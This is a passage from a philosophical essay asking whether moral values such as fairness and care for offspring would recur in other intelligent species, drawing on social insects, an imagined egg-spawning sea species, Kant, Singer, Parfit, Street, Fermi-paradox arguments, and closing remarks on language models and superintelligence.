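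Other philosophers and psychologists require abilities that probably only humans have. Westra and colleagues describe several of these views. Michael Tomasello thinks that norms depend on understanding what "we", as a group, expect of each other. Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm partly because of what they believe others think they ought to do. Richard Joyce thinks a moral animal has to be able to judge that an act is wrong. A honeybee that destroys an egg because it smells wrong meets none of these standards.

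### How the definition decides the number of cases

These positions partly reflect different interests. Powell wants to explain why both humans and insects live in large, highly cooperative societies, so she looks for something they have in common. Someone who wants to explain why humans cooperate so much more than chimpanzees will look for something humans have and chimpanzees lack. Both approaches can be reasonable, but the choice between them determines how many separate cases we have.

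| What a norm requires | Honeybees | Chimpanzees | Separate origins, including humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' reactions keep members to a pattern | Yes | Plausible, but mostly untested | At least several |
| Many members act against offenders, whoever the victim is | Yes | Disputed | Five, if ants, bees, wasps and termites count separately |
| A sense of how things should be | Possible | Possible | Unknown |
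| Shared reasons, or judgements of right and wrong | No | No clear evidence | One |

Five is a generous count for the second row, because ants, bees and wasps evolved from such similar ancestors. Counting them as one case would reduce the total to three.

Enforcement evolved repeatedly, but it can support very different rules, so even five cases would not be five cases of the same value. Insects enforce rules about who may lay eggs, who becomes a queen and who ranks above whom, whereas humans have never managed to keep most members of a society from having children. Much of human morality is about sharing and helping, but as Powell acknowledges, there is no evidence that insects punish nestmates for failing to share food or to help in other ways. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a mathematical model in 1992 that almost any behaviour can become stable, including behaviour that harms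 the whole group, if individuals punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish.

Under the strictest definition, humans are again our only case, and asking whether other intelligent species have norms becomes less informative, because an intelligent species, as defined at the beginning, can state and dispute rules and so would already meet most of that definition. We would know that its members could argue about whether a worker may raise a son, but not which side they would take.

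## Arguments about intelligent species we have not met

We have not met another intelligent species, so philosophers and biologists have imagined some, and have considered, for example, what an intelligent bee would think of killing drones. Some use imagined species to argue that morality could easily have been different. Others reply that such species could not evolve, or that careful reasoning would bring their values closer to ours.

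The arguments are easier to compare if we apply them to the same species. Suppose some large sea animals, which we can call spawners, have language, cumulative culture and the ability to argue about rules. Each pair releases 20,000 eggs over a lifetime and never looks after them. The larvae drift in the open sea, where predators eat nearly all of them. In a stable population, an average of two of the 20,000 survive. After a few years the survivors, who don't know who their parents are, join a group of adults and learn to talk by living among them.

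The models of cooperation suggest some of the spawners' values. Neighbours are hardly ever related, so by Hamilton's rule, selection would not favour helping kin. But the adults deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise cheats, so they might well value keeping agreements. It is harder to say whether they would think it wrong to let a larva die.

### Termites with a moral code

The best-known modern examples come from *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), in which the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson imagine intelligent aliens whose moral rules would disgust us. The aliens might approve of cannibalism, incest, killing their parents and eating each other's faeces. Many animals do some of these things to survive. Many termites, for example, lose the microbes that digest their food when they moult, and regain them by eating their nestmates' faeces. If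 humans had evolved from a different kind of animal, we might do the same and feel certain that it was right.

Ruse and Wilson argue that the emotion and reason people use to make moral choices develop under the influence of "epigenetic rules", inherited biases that make some beliefs and habits much easier to acquire than others. Natural selection shaped the human biases in one lineage with one way of life, so a species with a different history would probably have different biases and basic values. They also see no evidence that any one set of moral premises would be best for the survival of every civilised species, whatever its form or planet.

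The wavelength of light varies continuously, but people see the spectrum as a few bands. When speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart, the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. In an experiment with the Dani of New Guinea, whose language had very few colour words, volunteers learned an invented vocabulary about twice as fast if it followed these clusters. The pattern is very widespread among humans, but the cells of the human eye partly explain it, so we should not expect it in a species with different eyes.

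Ruse and Wilson develop incest most fully as their moral example. Children who live closely together before the age of about six seldom feel attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. An intelligent species whose young scattered across an ocean before they could recognise anyone would have no use for this inhibition and perhaps no rule against incest. The example shows how a human universal can be contingent, though it does not show that fairness is contingent.

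The list of alien customs is less decisive than it looks because it describes each custom narrowly. A termite philosopher could describe eating faeces as a way of sharing food or restoring a nestmate's health, both of which humans value, but killing one's parents is harder to describe in terms of values humans share.

### What counts as a disagreement

In 1985 Ruse published an essay called *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* For some species the answer is uninteresting. Species that spawn without touching would have no rule about rape, but they might condemn it as strongly as we do if someone explained it to them. They would disagree with us only if they understood that one individual was forcing another to mate and saw nothing wrong with it.

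In 1798, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant imagined a similar case, in which rational beings on another planet could not have a thought without saying it aloud. Such beings would hardly need a rule against lying, but they would not necessarily approve of lying.

Mogensen relies on this distinction in his account of phyletic contingency. He holds that if morality had evolved in a distantly related species with a very different social life, that species' moral beliefs would have differed correspondingly from ours. He thinks this should not disturb us if the other species merely had rules about matters that never arise for humans, or if it disagreed with us because of false beliefs or bad reasoning. Only brute disagreement, which has neither cause, would suggest that our values depend on our evolutionary history.

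The spawners let nearly all their young die, but this alone does not show that their basic values differ from ours. If they saved every larva, each generation would be 10,000 times as large as the last, and they would soon starve. Humans in that position might reluctantly let most of their young die too. The spawners may also believe that larvae feel nothing. Many people believe this about early human embryos, a large share of which die before anyone notices them.

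We can rule out both explanations by changing the case. Suppose that a spawner finds one larva trapped in a drying pool and accepts that it is in pain. The spawner could easily free it, and one more survivor would make no difference to the population. If the spawner has reasoned carefully and still sees no reason to help, and would say the same about a human infant, then it disagrees with us about a basic moral value.

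Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, also gives an example that needs no unusual biology. He imagines people who think they ought to hate their neighbours, but who know that their neighbours feel the same duty towards them, so both sides negotiate and manage to get along. He names this attitude after John Foster Dulles, an American secretary of state during the Cold War. People who loved their neighbours might cooperate just as much, so the benefits of cooperation would not determine which attitude evolves. However, Ruse does not show that the two systems would last equally well. People who hated each other would probably help less often when nobody was watching, and be quicker to treat an accident as an attack.

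### Three reasons to expect brute disagreement

Mogensen supports his thesis partly with evidence that humans inherited emotional biases from the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees and bonobos. He argues that if human morality grew out of the social life of African apes, a morality that grew out of another way of life should reflect that life. He cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who thinks modern ideas of property rest on an old tendency to respect whoever had something first. Gintis suspects that aliens with a genetic organisation like that of ants or termites would find our ideas of individuality and privacy curious, and probably incomprehensible.

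Knowing where a trait came from does not rule out other ways it could have arisen. Whales have horizontal tails because of their ancestry, but they share their streamlined shape with fish because both have to move through water. To apply this to morality, we would need to know which values depend on ancestry, like the angle of the tail, and which arise from shared conditions, like the streamlined shape. Gintis's evidence is mixed, since Mogensen notes that many kinds of animal respect prior possession. Also, aliens who could not understand privacy would not be disagreeing with us about it.

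The theory that morality evolved because it helped groups to cooperate and control competition among their members also supports the view that basic moral values are contingent, since species differ in what they have to control. Many human rules restrain people who try to dominate others, but squirrel monkeys show little dominance within their groups, so intelligent squirrel monkeys might have no need for such rules. Mogensen accepts that this would only be a difference in what the rules are about. But he adds that people apply their moral intuitions well beyond the conditions in which those intuitions were useful. Many condemn incest between siblings even in a story where several forms of birth control rule out a pregnancy. They also want to punish wrongdoers when the punishment would do no good.

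If eating larvae had once kept spawners' ancestors alive, spawners might still think it harmless when other food was plentiful, and they would then disagree with humans about the same act. But people sometimes notice that an intuition is no longer useful and give it up. The argument therefore makes it likely that the two species' first reactions would differ, but leaves open whether they would still disagree after discussion.

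Mogensen also argues from brute disagreement among humans. Besides Brandt's study of the Hopi, he discusses experiments, published in 2010, in which Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser presented moral dilemmas to Mayan farmers in Chiapas, Mexico. The farmers and people who had answered similar questions online both thought it worse to harm someone intentionally than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. But only the online participants thought it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act.

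Abarbanell and Hauser checked whether the farmers thought failing to act contributed as much to the harm as acting. The farmers thought acting contributed more, but attached no moral importance to this. Mayans who lived in a city answered more like the online participants, so the farmers' view may come from life in a small, close-knit community.

Mogensen infers that if humans disagree this much, species with very different societies should disagree more, since human societies cover only a small part of the range found among social animals. This is a reasonable inference about the amount of disagreement, but it doesn't show which values would vary. The farmers and the online participants disagreed about how to judge omissions, but both seem to have thought harming people was bad. A species could differ from us on many such questions and still share our concern about harm.

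### Could intelligent bees exist?

Darwin's example assumes that a species could have human intelligence and still breed as hive bees do. The American biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts this. He argues that a capacity for morality depends on biological traits including a long childhood, dependence on others and pair bonds. If he is right, an intelligent bee with a moral code may be biologically impossible, and we can't use its imagined opinions as evidence of what intelligent species might value.

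A plausible causal explanation supports this reply. Large brains take years to grow and fill with useful knowledge, and during those years the young need protection. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues in *Braintrust* (2011) that the feelings behind morality began in mammals as care for offspring and later extended to mates, relatives and friends. A species that spawned and never cared for its offspring would, on this account, lack the feelings from which a conscience could develop.

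If Schloss is right, some values that depend on biology could still be universal among intelligent species. Care for children would depend on having a long childhood, but every intelligent species would have one. Darwin's bees and the spawners would then be irrelevant to p, the share of intelligent species that hold a value, because intelligent species like them could not exist.

But Schloss's list comes from humans, the only species known to have a moral code. Every human trait, including the chin, has so far accompanied moral codes, so the human case alone can't show which traits are necessary for one. We therefore need a reason to think that each item on the list contributes to having a moral code, and it helps to look for animals that have some of the items but not others.

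| Proposed requirement | Reason to expect it in other intelligent species | Animals that separate it from related traits |
|---|---|---|
| A long period of learning | Strong: each generation has to acquire the culture of the last | None that have cumulative culture on a human scale |
| Dependence on carers | Moderate: carers protect the young while their brains develop | Octopuses have complex brains, but their hatchlings get no care |
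| Pair bonds | Weak: relatives or other group members can share the work | Chimpanzees have long childhoods without pair bonds |

None of these animals has a moral code, so they cannot refute Schloss. The octopus may support him, since most octopuses live short, largely solitary lives and pass on no culture that we know of. But these animals show that traits which occur together in humans can occur separately. Honeybees meet one of his requirements, because their larvae depend completely on adult workers for food. Naked mole-rats live in colonies with a breeding queen, yet they have mammalian brains and can live for thirty years.

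The strongest item on the list is a long period of learning, which follows almost directly from the definition of an intelligent species. Spawners can meet this requirement without parents if adults tolerate the young that join them and let them learn. The adults would then have a reason to value their pupils, which might give them something like our concern for children. But this concern would begin only when the young joined the group, so it would not extend to larvae still in the pool.

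### Reason as a route to agreement

Even if spawners could evolve, they might come to agree with us through reasoning. *What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality* (Practical Ethics, 2010) raises the possibility that morality instead depends on our own biology and surroundings. The physicist Paul Davies had suggested that a message to aliens should focus on Einstein rather than Bach, because physics is the same everywhere while music may depend too much on human biology. If morality is like music in this way, advanced aliens might have nothing corresponding to it. Aliens who destroyed us would then be outside morality, and it would be a mistake to think of them as wicked.

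Kant thought morality was more like physics in this respect. He held that the moral law applies to all rational beings and does not depend on human nature. To test a plan, we ask whether we could will that everyone act on the same principle. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails the test. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan could not work. The argument has no premise about human feelings, and it would apply to spawners if they made promises.

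Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about alien morality, says that if moral judgements reflect standards binding on all rational beings, any rational species would have to share them. This conclusion needs another premise, because a standard can bind those who do not recognise it, as the earlier distinction between binding and cross-species universals allows. Kant thought that rational beings were aware of the moral law, but that is a further claim about their minds. A spawner could be good at mathematics and strategy without this awareness.

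The test is also less helpful with the larva. Spawners could all act on the principle of leaving larvae alone, and they already do. Kant also argued that we should help others because anyone may need help and so cannot will a world in which nobody gives it. An adult spawner might accept this as a reason to help other adults but not larvae, since it will never be a larva again. Kant's duties are owed to rational beings, and a larva cannot yet reason. His argument therefore supports keeping promises across species much better than it supports caring for the young.

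An argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer is more likely to apply to the larva. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he describes how individuals who have to defend their conduct to a group must offer reasons that others could accept, rather than simply say that it benefits them. They can then ask why the same reasons should not apply to outsiders, and they may come to see their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because those who step on it may travel further than they intended.

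Spawners would often have to defend their conduct to other adults. Suppose they agree that ignoring an adult in pain is wrong because pain is bad for whoever feels it. A spawner could point out that the larva in the pool is also in pain. The others would have to help it, find a relevant difference between larvae and adults, or admit that pain was not their real reason for helping adults.

Spawners might choose the last option and help each other only because adults can return favours. They could apply this principle consistently to everyone and still exclude larvae. Sidgwick hoped that intelligence would improve a bee's morals, but he recognised that a consistent egoist could refuse to take an impartial view. Reasoning can extend an existing concern for others, but it is much less clear that it can create one.

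Human history gives further reason for caution. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that many groups ended their own mistreatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Larvae could not do so either. Singer's argument has been available for decades, but most people have not followed it as far as he hoped.

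In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit made the broader claim that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles.

His claim is compatible with phyletic contingency. Mogensen stresses that a brute disagreement may still be resolvable, because someone may find a consideration that settles it. He cites Parfit's earlier remark that non-religious ethics is a young subject. Humans and spawners could therefore start with opposite intuitions about the larva and end up agreeing.

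But the claim is hard to test, because nobody has met Parfit's conditions. It would also become trivial if we treated every remaining disagreement as proof of a distorting influence, so we would need a way to identify distortions independently of the disagreement. A spawner that ignores the larva out of fear of blame is obviously under a distorting influence, but one that calmly feels no concern may not be, unless we assume that a clear-sighted being would care.

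Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce convergence, so we can expect rational and informed people to settle many of their present disputes. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) challenges this inference on the grounds that people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with argument. The Forethought essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If much human agreement came about this way, it is weak evidence that spawners would reach the same views by reasoning.

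### Coherent eccentrics

The American philosopher Sharon Street denies that good reasoning guarantees agreement. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people who make no factual mistakes and whose very strange values are perfectly consistent. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. Another, taken from Parfit, is a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday.

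Parfit thought this man was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. Street replies that real people with such preferences would almost certainly be confused, which makes it hard to imagine someone who is not. Once we imagine the man in full, with plans and feelings that consistently match his preference, she sees no mistake in his reasoning. In her view, his values differ from ours, and he has missed no facts that would change them.

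Parfit can answer that the man has missed a fact, which is that he has a reason to avoid agony on any day. The two philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, so the example can't settle their dispute, but it clarifies what convergence requires. If being rational means only having consistent aims and accurate beliefs about the world, rational beings can disagree about almost anything. If it also means responding correctly to moral reasons, they will agree, but only because the definition requires it.

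We can also ask whether eccentrics of this kind could evolve. Hopster describes a similar dispute over Street's other examples, such as the judgement that plants are more valuable than people, or that the colour purple is a reason to scream. Some realists reply that such judgements are unintelligible, or that not every logical possibility is relevant. Hopster suggests counting a possibility as nearby if it might easily evolve in a replay of the history of life.

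By that standard, a species of Caligulas is unlikely, because its members would injure each other too often to raise young or keep a culture going. Animals that ignored future Tuesdays would fail to prepare for one day in seven, and selection would probably remove them too. The spawners are much more plausible, because many successful animals on Earth abandon thousands of eggs. A spawner who felt nothing for larvae could be consistent and leave as many descendants as its neighbours, so neither logic nor natural selection would correct its indifference.

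### How far reflection can be expected to converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree about what is good if they had far more time and help to think about it. Their Forethought essay is mainly about humanity's future, but they use aliens as a test case. Beings with very different starting points might all come to agree, or only those who started close together might.

The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close, whichever directions they choose. If they each walk a hundred miles, they may end up very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, and their present agreement may be due only to that.

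Suppose, for example, two humans start 1 unit apart, and a human and a spawner start 100 units apart. Each then takes 10,000 steps of 1 unit in random directions. If nothing guides the steps, the typical distance afterwards is √(D² + 20,000), where D is the starting distance. The table compares this with two kinds of guided reflection, in which thinkers also move 1% of the way towards some fixed view before each step.

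| Pair | No guidance | Everyone drawn to one view | Each species drawn to its own view, 100 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 141 | 10 | 10 |
| A human and a spawner | 173 | 10 | 100 |

Two humans end up equally close in both of the last two columns. If people who reflected for a long time came to agree, that would be evidence against unguided wandering. But only by studying a thinker from another species could we tell whether they had found a view that any intelligent species would reach or one that suits human nature.

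Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring even humans' moral views close enough together. They describe many "free parameters", questions that a moral theory leaves open and people could answer differently. For example, two people might both become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it. The Forethought essay argues that if there are no independent moral facts, it is hard to see why different people would settle on the same answers.

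The spawners show how much can depend on one such parameter. For every spawner that reaches adulthood, about 10,000 larvae die. If a larva's death matters a thousandth as much as an adult's, these deaths together matter ten times as much as one adult's, and reducing them might be the species' most urgent task. If a larva's death matters only a millionth as much, together they matter a hundredth as much as one adult's. A human utilitarian and a spawner utilitarian could agree on every principle and still choose opposite policies because they disagreed about how much a larva's death matters.

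Thinkers may also refuse to follow an argument to its conclusion. The Forethought essay gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests first. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Similarly, human parents might not want to follow an argument that would stop them loving their own children more than other children, and spawners might not want to follow one that would make them mourn 10,000 larvae.

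Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if there are moral facts to discover. But they expect the truth to seem strange to most people, who might believe it without acting on it. Many people already think they should give more to charity and don't. A spawner could likewise become convinced that larvae matter and still not help them. Whether it would then share our value depends on whether holding a value requires acting on it.

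### What an imagined species can establish

An imagined species can refute a claim about what must be true. If someone says that every possible rational being would care about its young, a coherent description of a rational species that spawns and does not care about its young is a counterexample. People can disagree about whether such a description is coherent, as Street's critics show.

It is much harder to learn how common a value is by imagining species. We can imagine an intelligent termite whether or not one could evolve. Our success in imagining it is equally likely on every hypothesis about how common the value is, so it should not change our estimate. The person who invents the species also chooses its values. Ruse and Wilson gave their aliens customs that would disgust us, but they could just as easily have described termites who divided food equally and pitied strangers.

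Mogensen admits that predicting what might have evolved can look more like science fiction than science. But even Gould thought some general features were predictable, such as matching left and right sides in animals that move around. Some predictions about values may also be better supported than others. The prediction that spawners would care little about relatives they cannot identify has some support because it follows from Hamilton's rule, but a prediction about how they would treat their dead would be a guess.

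The evidence from an imagined species is therefore only about as strong as the biology behind it. Several of the spawners' traits exist separately in animals on Earth, including huge numbers of eggs and complex brains without parental care. No known species combines these traits with language, and we do not know whether the combination is impossible or has just never had the chance to evolve. People who disagree about whether the spawners are plausible are mostly making different guesses about which is true.

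## Could other civilisations or artificial minds supply a second case?

A real spawner would tell us more than an imagined one, as long as its ancestors had acquired language and moral rules separately from ours, it had not learned its values from us, and we had some way to find out what those values were.

A species from another planet would probably meet the first condition better than any animal on Earth, because it would share no ancestor with us. But in *The ethics of ET*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan points out that life on Mars or on a meteorite might have the same origin as life here, which would make it one more example of homology.

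Another civilisation's values could be hard to learn. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, expect our first exchanges to be about mathematics, since anything subjective would be difficult to convey. If the civilisation were 50 light years away, we would wait a century for each answer, which might come from only one faction of a divided population. Rakic and Katić (2025), in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, raise the possibility that humans lack the senses to notice some intelligent beings. Such beings could not serve as a second case until we found a way to observe them.

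Copying is a problem because radio signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century. Anyone within a hundred light years could have studied us before we knew they existed. If they then told us they believed in fair shares, they might be repeating what they had heard, or saying what they thought we wanted to hear. Broadcasts they had made for each other would be better evidence. Baum and colleagues imagine picking up another planet's old television shows and military messages. Anthropologists would probably stay interested in these even if the public soon lost interest, as Baum and colleagues suspect it would.

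| Discovery | Separate origin | Values we could identify | No copying from us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes on another planet | Yes, unless life travelled between the planets | None | Yes |
| Ruins of a dead civilisation | Very probably | A few, with much guesswork | Yes |
| Broadcasts not meant for us | Very probably | Many, if we could translate them | Probably |
| A conversation | Very probably | Many, in time | Doubtful |

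Suppose we chose a value before looking at either species, started from the uniform prior used earlier, and found that humans hold the value. If a second species also held it, the chance would rise from 19% to 27% that more than nine-tenths of intelligent species do. If the second species lacked it, that chance would fall to about 3%, so we would learn more from an exception than from agreement.

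### What microbes would change

Mulgan thinks the first alien life we discover might be microorganisms under the ice of a distant moon. It is unlikely to be a civilisation that could communicate with us. Finding even microorganisms would teach us a great deal about how common life is, because humans have explored only a tiny part of the galaxy. If life arose twice within that small sample, it must have arisen a vast number of times elsewhere.

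Finding microbes with a separate origin would not directly change our estimate of how many intelligent species hold a given moral value, since microbes have no moral values. Mulgan thinks it would still lend some support to objective values because it bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzling absence of visible civilisations. He sorts the explanations into four groups: life is rare, intelligence is rare, civilisations can't spread through the galaxy, or they won't. Finding life with a separate origin would rule out the first group and make the other three more probable.

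A weakness of the "won't" explanations is that every civilisation able to spread would have to choose not to. Mulgan argues that this would be less surprising if there were objective values that motivated any being who understood the universe well enough, whatever its biology. Evidence for the "won't" explanations would therefore also be evidence for such values.

The reasoning is valid, but the effect may be small. Suppose we first gave the four groups probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the discovery ruled out the first group, the other three would rise to 50%, 33% and 17%. Rare intelligence and unwillingness to spread would rise in the same proportion, so rare intelligence would still be three times as probable. The starting figures are also subjective. Mulgan reports the science writer Stephen Webb's impression that physicists tend to assume life is common, while biologists tend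 to favour explanations in which life or intelligence is rare.

The values in Mulgan's argument are also unlike the ones people usually hope are universal. If advanced species wanted as much happiness as possible, they would fill the galaxy with happy beings, and we would notice. To stay out of sight, they would need other values, such as a wish to contemplate the universe without disturbing it, or a conviction that nothing is worth doing. Mulgan accepts that many humans reject these values. Even if he is right that advanced species agree about something, that gives us no particular reason to think they agree about fairness or care for kin.

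### The zoo hypothesis

One of the "won't" explanations does involve a recognisable moral rule. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that other civilisations know about us but leave us alone, as if we were animals in a nature reserve. Baum and colleagues suggest that they may be waiting for us to reach some milestone, such as international unity or a sustainable way of life. If this were true, a rule against interfering with less advanced species would be a strong candidate for a moral value universal across species.

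In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart objected that any explanation of this kind has to hold for every civilisation in the galaxy throughout its history, since a single exception could have settled here or left visible traces. If each of 100 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of always keeping the rule, the chance that all of them kept it would be 37%. With 1,000 civilisations it would be 0.004%. Mulgan adds that one maverick group, or even one individual, might be enough to break the silence.

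Defenders can reply that the civilisations are not independent. An old and powerful one might enforce the rule on the rest, which would make universal obedience much easier to explain. But then the silence would be evidence of that civilisation's values, while the others would be obeying out of prudence. We could not count each obedient civilisation as a separate case, as with European empires and the spread of liberal laws.

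Mulgan himself replies that a brief exception would not matter, because the galaxy is so old and so large that we would almost certainly miss a civilisation that was visible for only a short time. The rule has to apply only to civilisations that last, and he suggests that nobody can build a lasting, visible civilisation without the kind of understanding that also reveals objective values. This would answer Hart, but only if such values exist and understanding them changes what a being wants. Much of the dispute is about whether those two conditions hold.

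In 2024, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch defended the zoo hypothesis by arguing that the other explanations are so weak that either there are no other technological civilisations in the galaxy or they are hiding from us. This leaves open the possibility that the galaxy has no other technological civilisation whose values we could compare with ours.

The hypothesis is also very hard to test. Baum and colleagues mention that observers might hide among the asteroids, where a thorough search could eventually find them, or surround the Earth with an artificial sky that looks empty. No telescope could provide evidence against the second possibility. Many other motives would produce the same silence. Webb's list includes civilisations that hide out of fear, have moved into virtual reality, or prefer to live near black holes because energy is abundant there. We therefore can't tell from an empty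 sky whether our neighbours respect us, fear each other or do not exist.

### Do only cooperative civilisations last?

Some writers think we can predict the values of any civilisation we find. A species with powerful technology can destroy itself, and a more aggressive species is likely to do so sooner. Long-lived civilisations are also much easier to find, because they are more likely to exist at the same time as us. We should therefore expect the ones we find to be cooperative.

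Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, defend a strong form of this argument. The median Earth-like planet is about two billion years older than Earth, so many civilisations may have had far longer than us to face the risk of destroying themselves. Ćirković and Katić think the survivors would probably be morally superior to humans, meaning they would reason well about what is right and consistently act on it. They conclude that we have a moral duty to look for these civilisations, partly because we could learn from them.

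Baum and colleagues give a more cautious version of the argument. If no civilisation can keep expanding exponentially without exhausting its resources, those that survive will have learned to live within limits and will have less reason to take what belongs to others. The exception would be a civilisation that expanded as fast as it could sustain.

Even if the argument is sound, we can infer little from it about intelligent species in general. Suppose that 99% of civilisations are aggressive and remain detectable for 1,000 years, while 1% are cooperative and remain detectable for a million. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate, about 91% of those we could detect at any moment would be cooperative. The first species we detected would probably be cooperative, and we might conclude that cooperation was normal even though 99% of intelligent species had lacked it.

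The physicist Adrian Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, doubts that survival favours cooperative species. Inhabited planets are valuable, but they are so far apart that a predatory species would struggle to find one unless its inhabitants advertised themselves. Conspicuous species would then tend to die out. Those that survived might have hidden on purpose, lacked the initiative to explore, or been so strange that nobody recognised them as alive.

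Kent sees a difficulty in his own account. A species that attacks a conspicuous neighbour may reveal itself to others, and if this danger deters every predator, the conspicuous neighbour is safe. He therefore expects a mixture of cautious predators, watchers and species that stay at home. Even a species with no interest in conquest might destroy a conspicuous neighbour to stop it drawing attention to the area.

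Kent also answers the suggestion that advanced species would have outgrown such behaviour. Everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, he argues, and human history gives little reason to expect that competition to disappear. Conquest would not need the support of a whole civilisation either. He imagines "three bored undergraduate Sirians" taking over the Earth as a holiday project with borrowed laboratory equipment. He accepts that cooperation may be the better strategy, and that his own hypothesis may be wrong.

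Kent's argument is about relations between civilisations, and the argument from longevity is mostly about relations within them, so both could be correct. In the models described earlier, the same conditions could favour being honest with neighbours and cheating outsiders. A species could survive for a million years by keeping peace among its own members while treating other civilisations ruthlessly.

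Peace within a civilisation could also have several causes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* considers how the main danger civilisations face would affect which values survive. The table lists possible motives beside his examples.

| Main danger | Civilisations that survive | What might explain their survival |
|---|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful ones | Tolerance, fear of retaliation, or a worldwide dictatorship |
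| Climate change or exhausted resources | Those that coordinate well | Concern for descendants, or strict obedience |
| Dangerous research | Careful ones | Concern for others, or simple caution |
| Asteroids and exploding stars | Lucky ones | Almost any values |

In each of the first three rows, survival requires restraint, but a species can restrain itself without caring about anyone else. Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction between people who protect ecosystems for human benefit and people who protect them for the ecosystems' sake, though both groups would leave a forest standing. An intelligent hive that suppressed every internal conflict might survive these dangers better than humans and still kill its drones every autumn, and the spawners could abolish war while continuing to ignore their larvae.

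### Estimating distant values from human ones

Oesterheld has also tried to work out what distant civilisations value without waiting to find one, for a reason that comes from decision theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who reasons exactly as you do, your choice is evidence of theirs, so some theorists think you should cooperate even if you will never meet. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this argument to a universe, or collection of universes, large enough to contain many beings who reason as we do. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they do the same for ours. To act on this, we need some idea of what they value.

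Oesterheld proposes two sources of evidence. The first is humans, especially those who accept this kind of reasoning. Since there are very few of them, he looks at groups who seem likely to accept it, including members of the online forum LessWrong. Surveys found them overwhelmingly liberal and more concerned about animals than most people in Western countries. The second is knowledge of the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He suggests listing human values and then asking whether these processes would favour each of them on other planets too.

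Oesterheld narrows the question by considering only what beings want for places far away. Distant civilisations cannot benefit from how we treat their friends, but they may care what our society is like. Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about distant things than near ones, and he expects the same of other intelligent species because planning far ahead and dealing with immediate surroundings are different tasks.

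He then looks at research on what people want for distant societies. Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal cannabis or success in limiting climate change. Participants considered how the change would affect crime, wealth, people's competence and much else. Only their view of whether it would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether they supported the change now. If other species were similar, they might want us to be benevolent more than they wanted us to be rich.

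Oesterheld treats this result as an illustration. He notes that it may not carry over to alien societies, and that a devout Jain and a devout Salafi Muslim would probably disagree about what benevolence involves. He claims only "at least weak evidence" about the values of distant civilisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work on the idea says the topic is not currently a research priority for the institute.

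Human surveys can only supply candidate values, since we would be picking them because humans hold them. Any support for their being universal has to come from the second step, which has all the difficulties of models and repeated evolution. Oesterheld himself warns against inventing stories about why some human practice must be universal, and says we would also need to think of values that nobody on Earth holds.

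The method is more useful for his purpose than for ours. Someone who has to choose how to act can reasonably follow a weak guess if there is nothing better. A wrong guess matters less if values vary gradually between species, because a guess that is wrong about one species may still suit another. If species' values form small, widely separated clusters, even a slightly wrong guess may suit none of them.

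### Artificial minds

We can question artificial systems today, which we cannot do with aliens. But language models, the systems that converse best, are poor candidates for a second case. They learn by predicting human writing, and their developers then train them further to behave in ways that people approve of. Any claim in their output that promises matter is therefore inherited from us.

Agreement between models has the same weakness. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models had preferences that were more consistent and more alike. But the models had learned from much of the same text, so this is weak evidence that separate minds converge on the same values. Francis Galton's question about whether similar marriage customs arose independently applies even more strongly to these models.

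Future systems might move further from their starting point. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests eight principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold, but states that there is no empirical evidence for them. He has high confidence that such a system would see reason to treat weaker beings as it hoped its own successors would treat it. He has low confidence that it would favour its family, because that habit may come from biology. This speculation would reverse the usual expectation that care for kin is the value most likely to be universal. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, because neither field yet has anything to experiment on.

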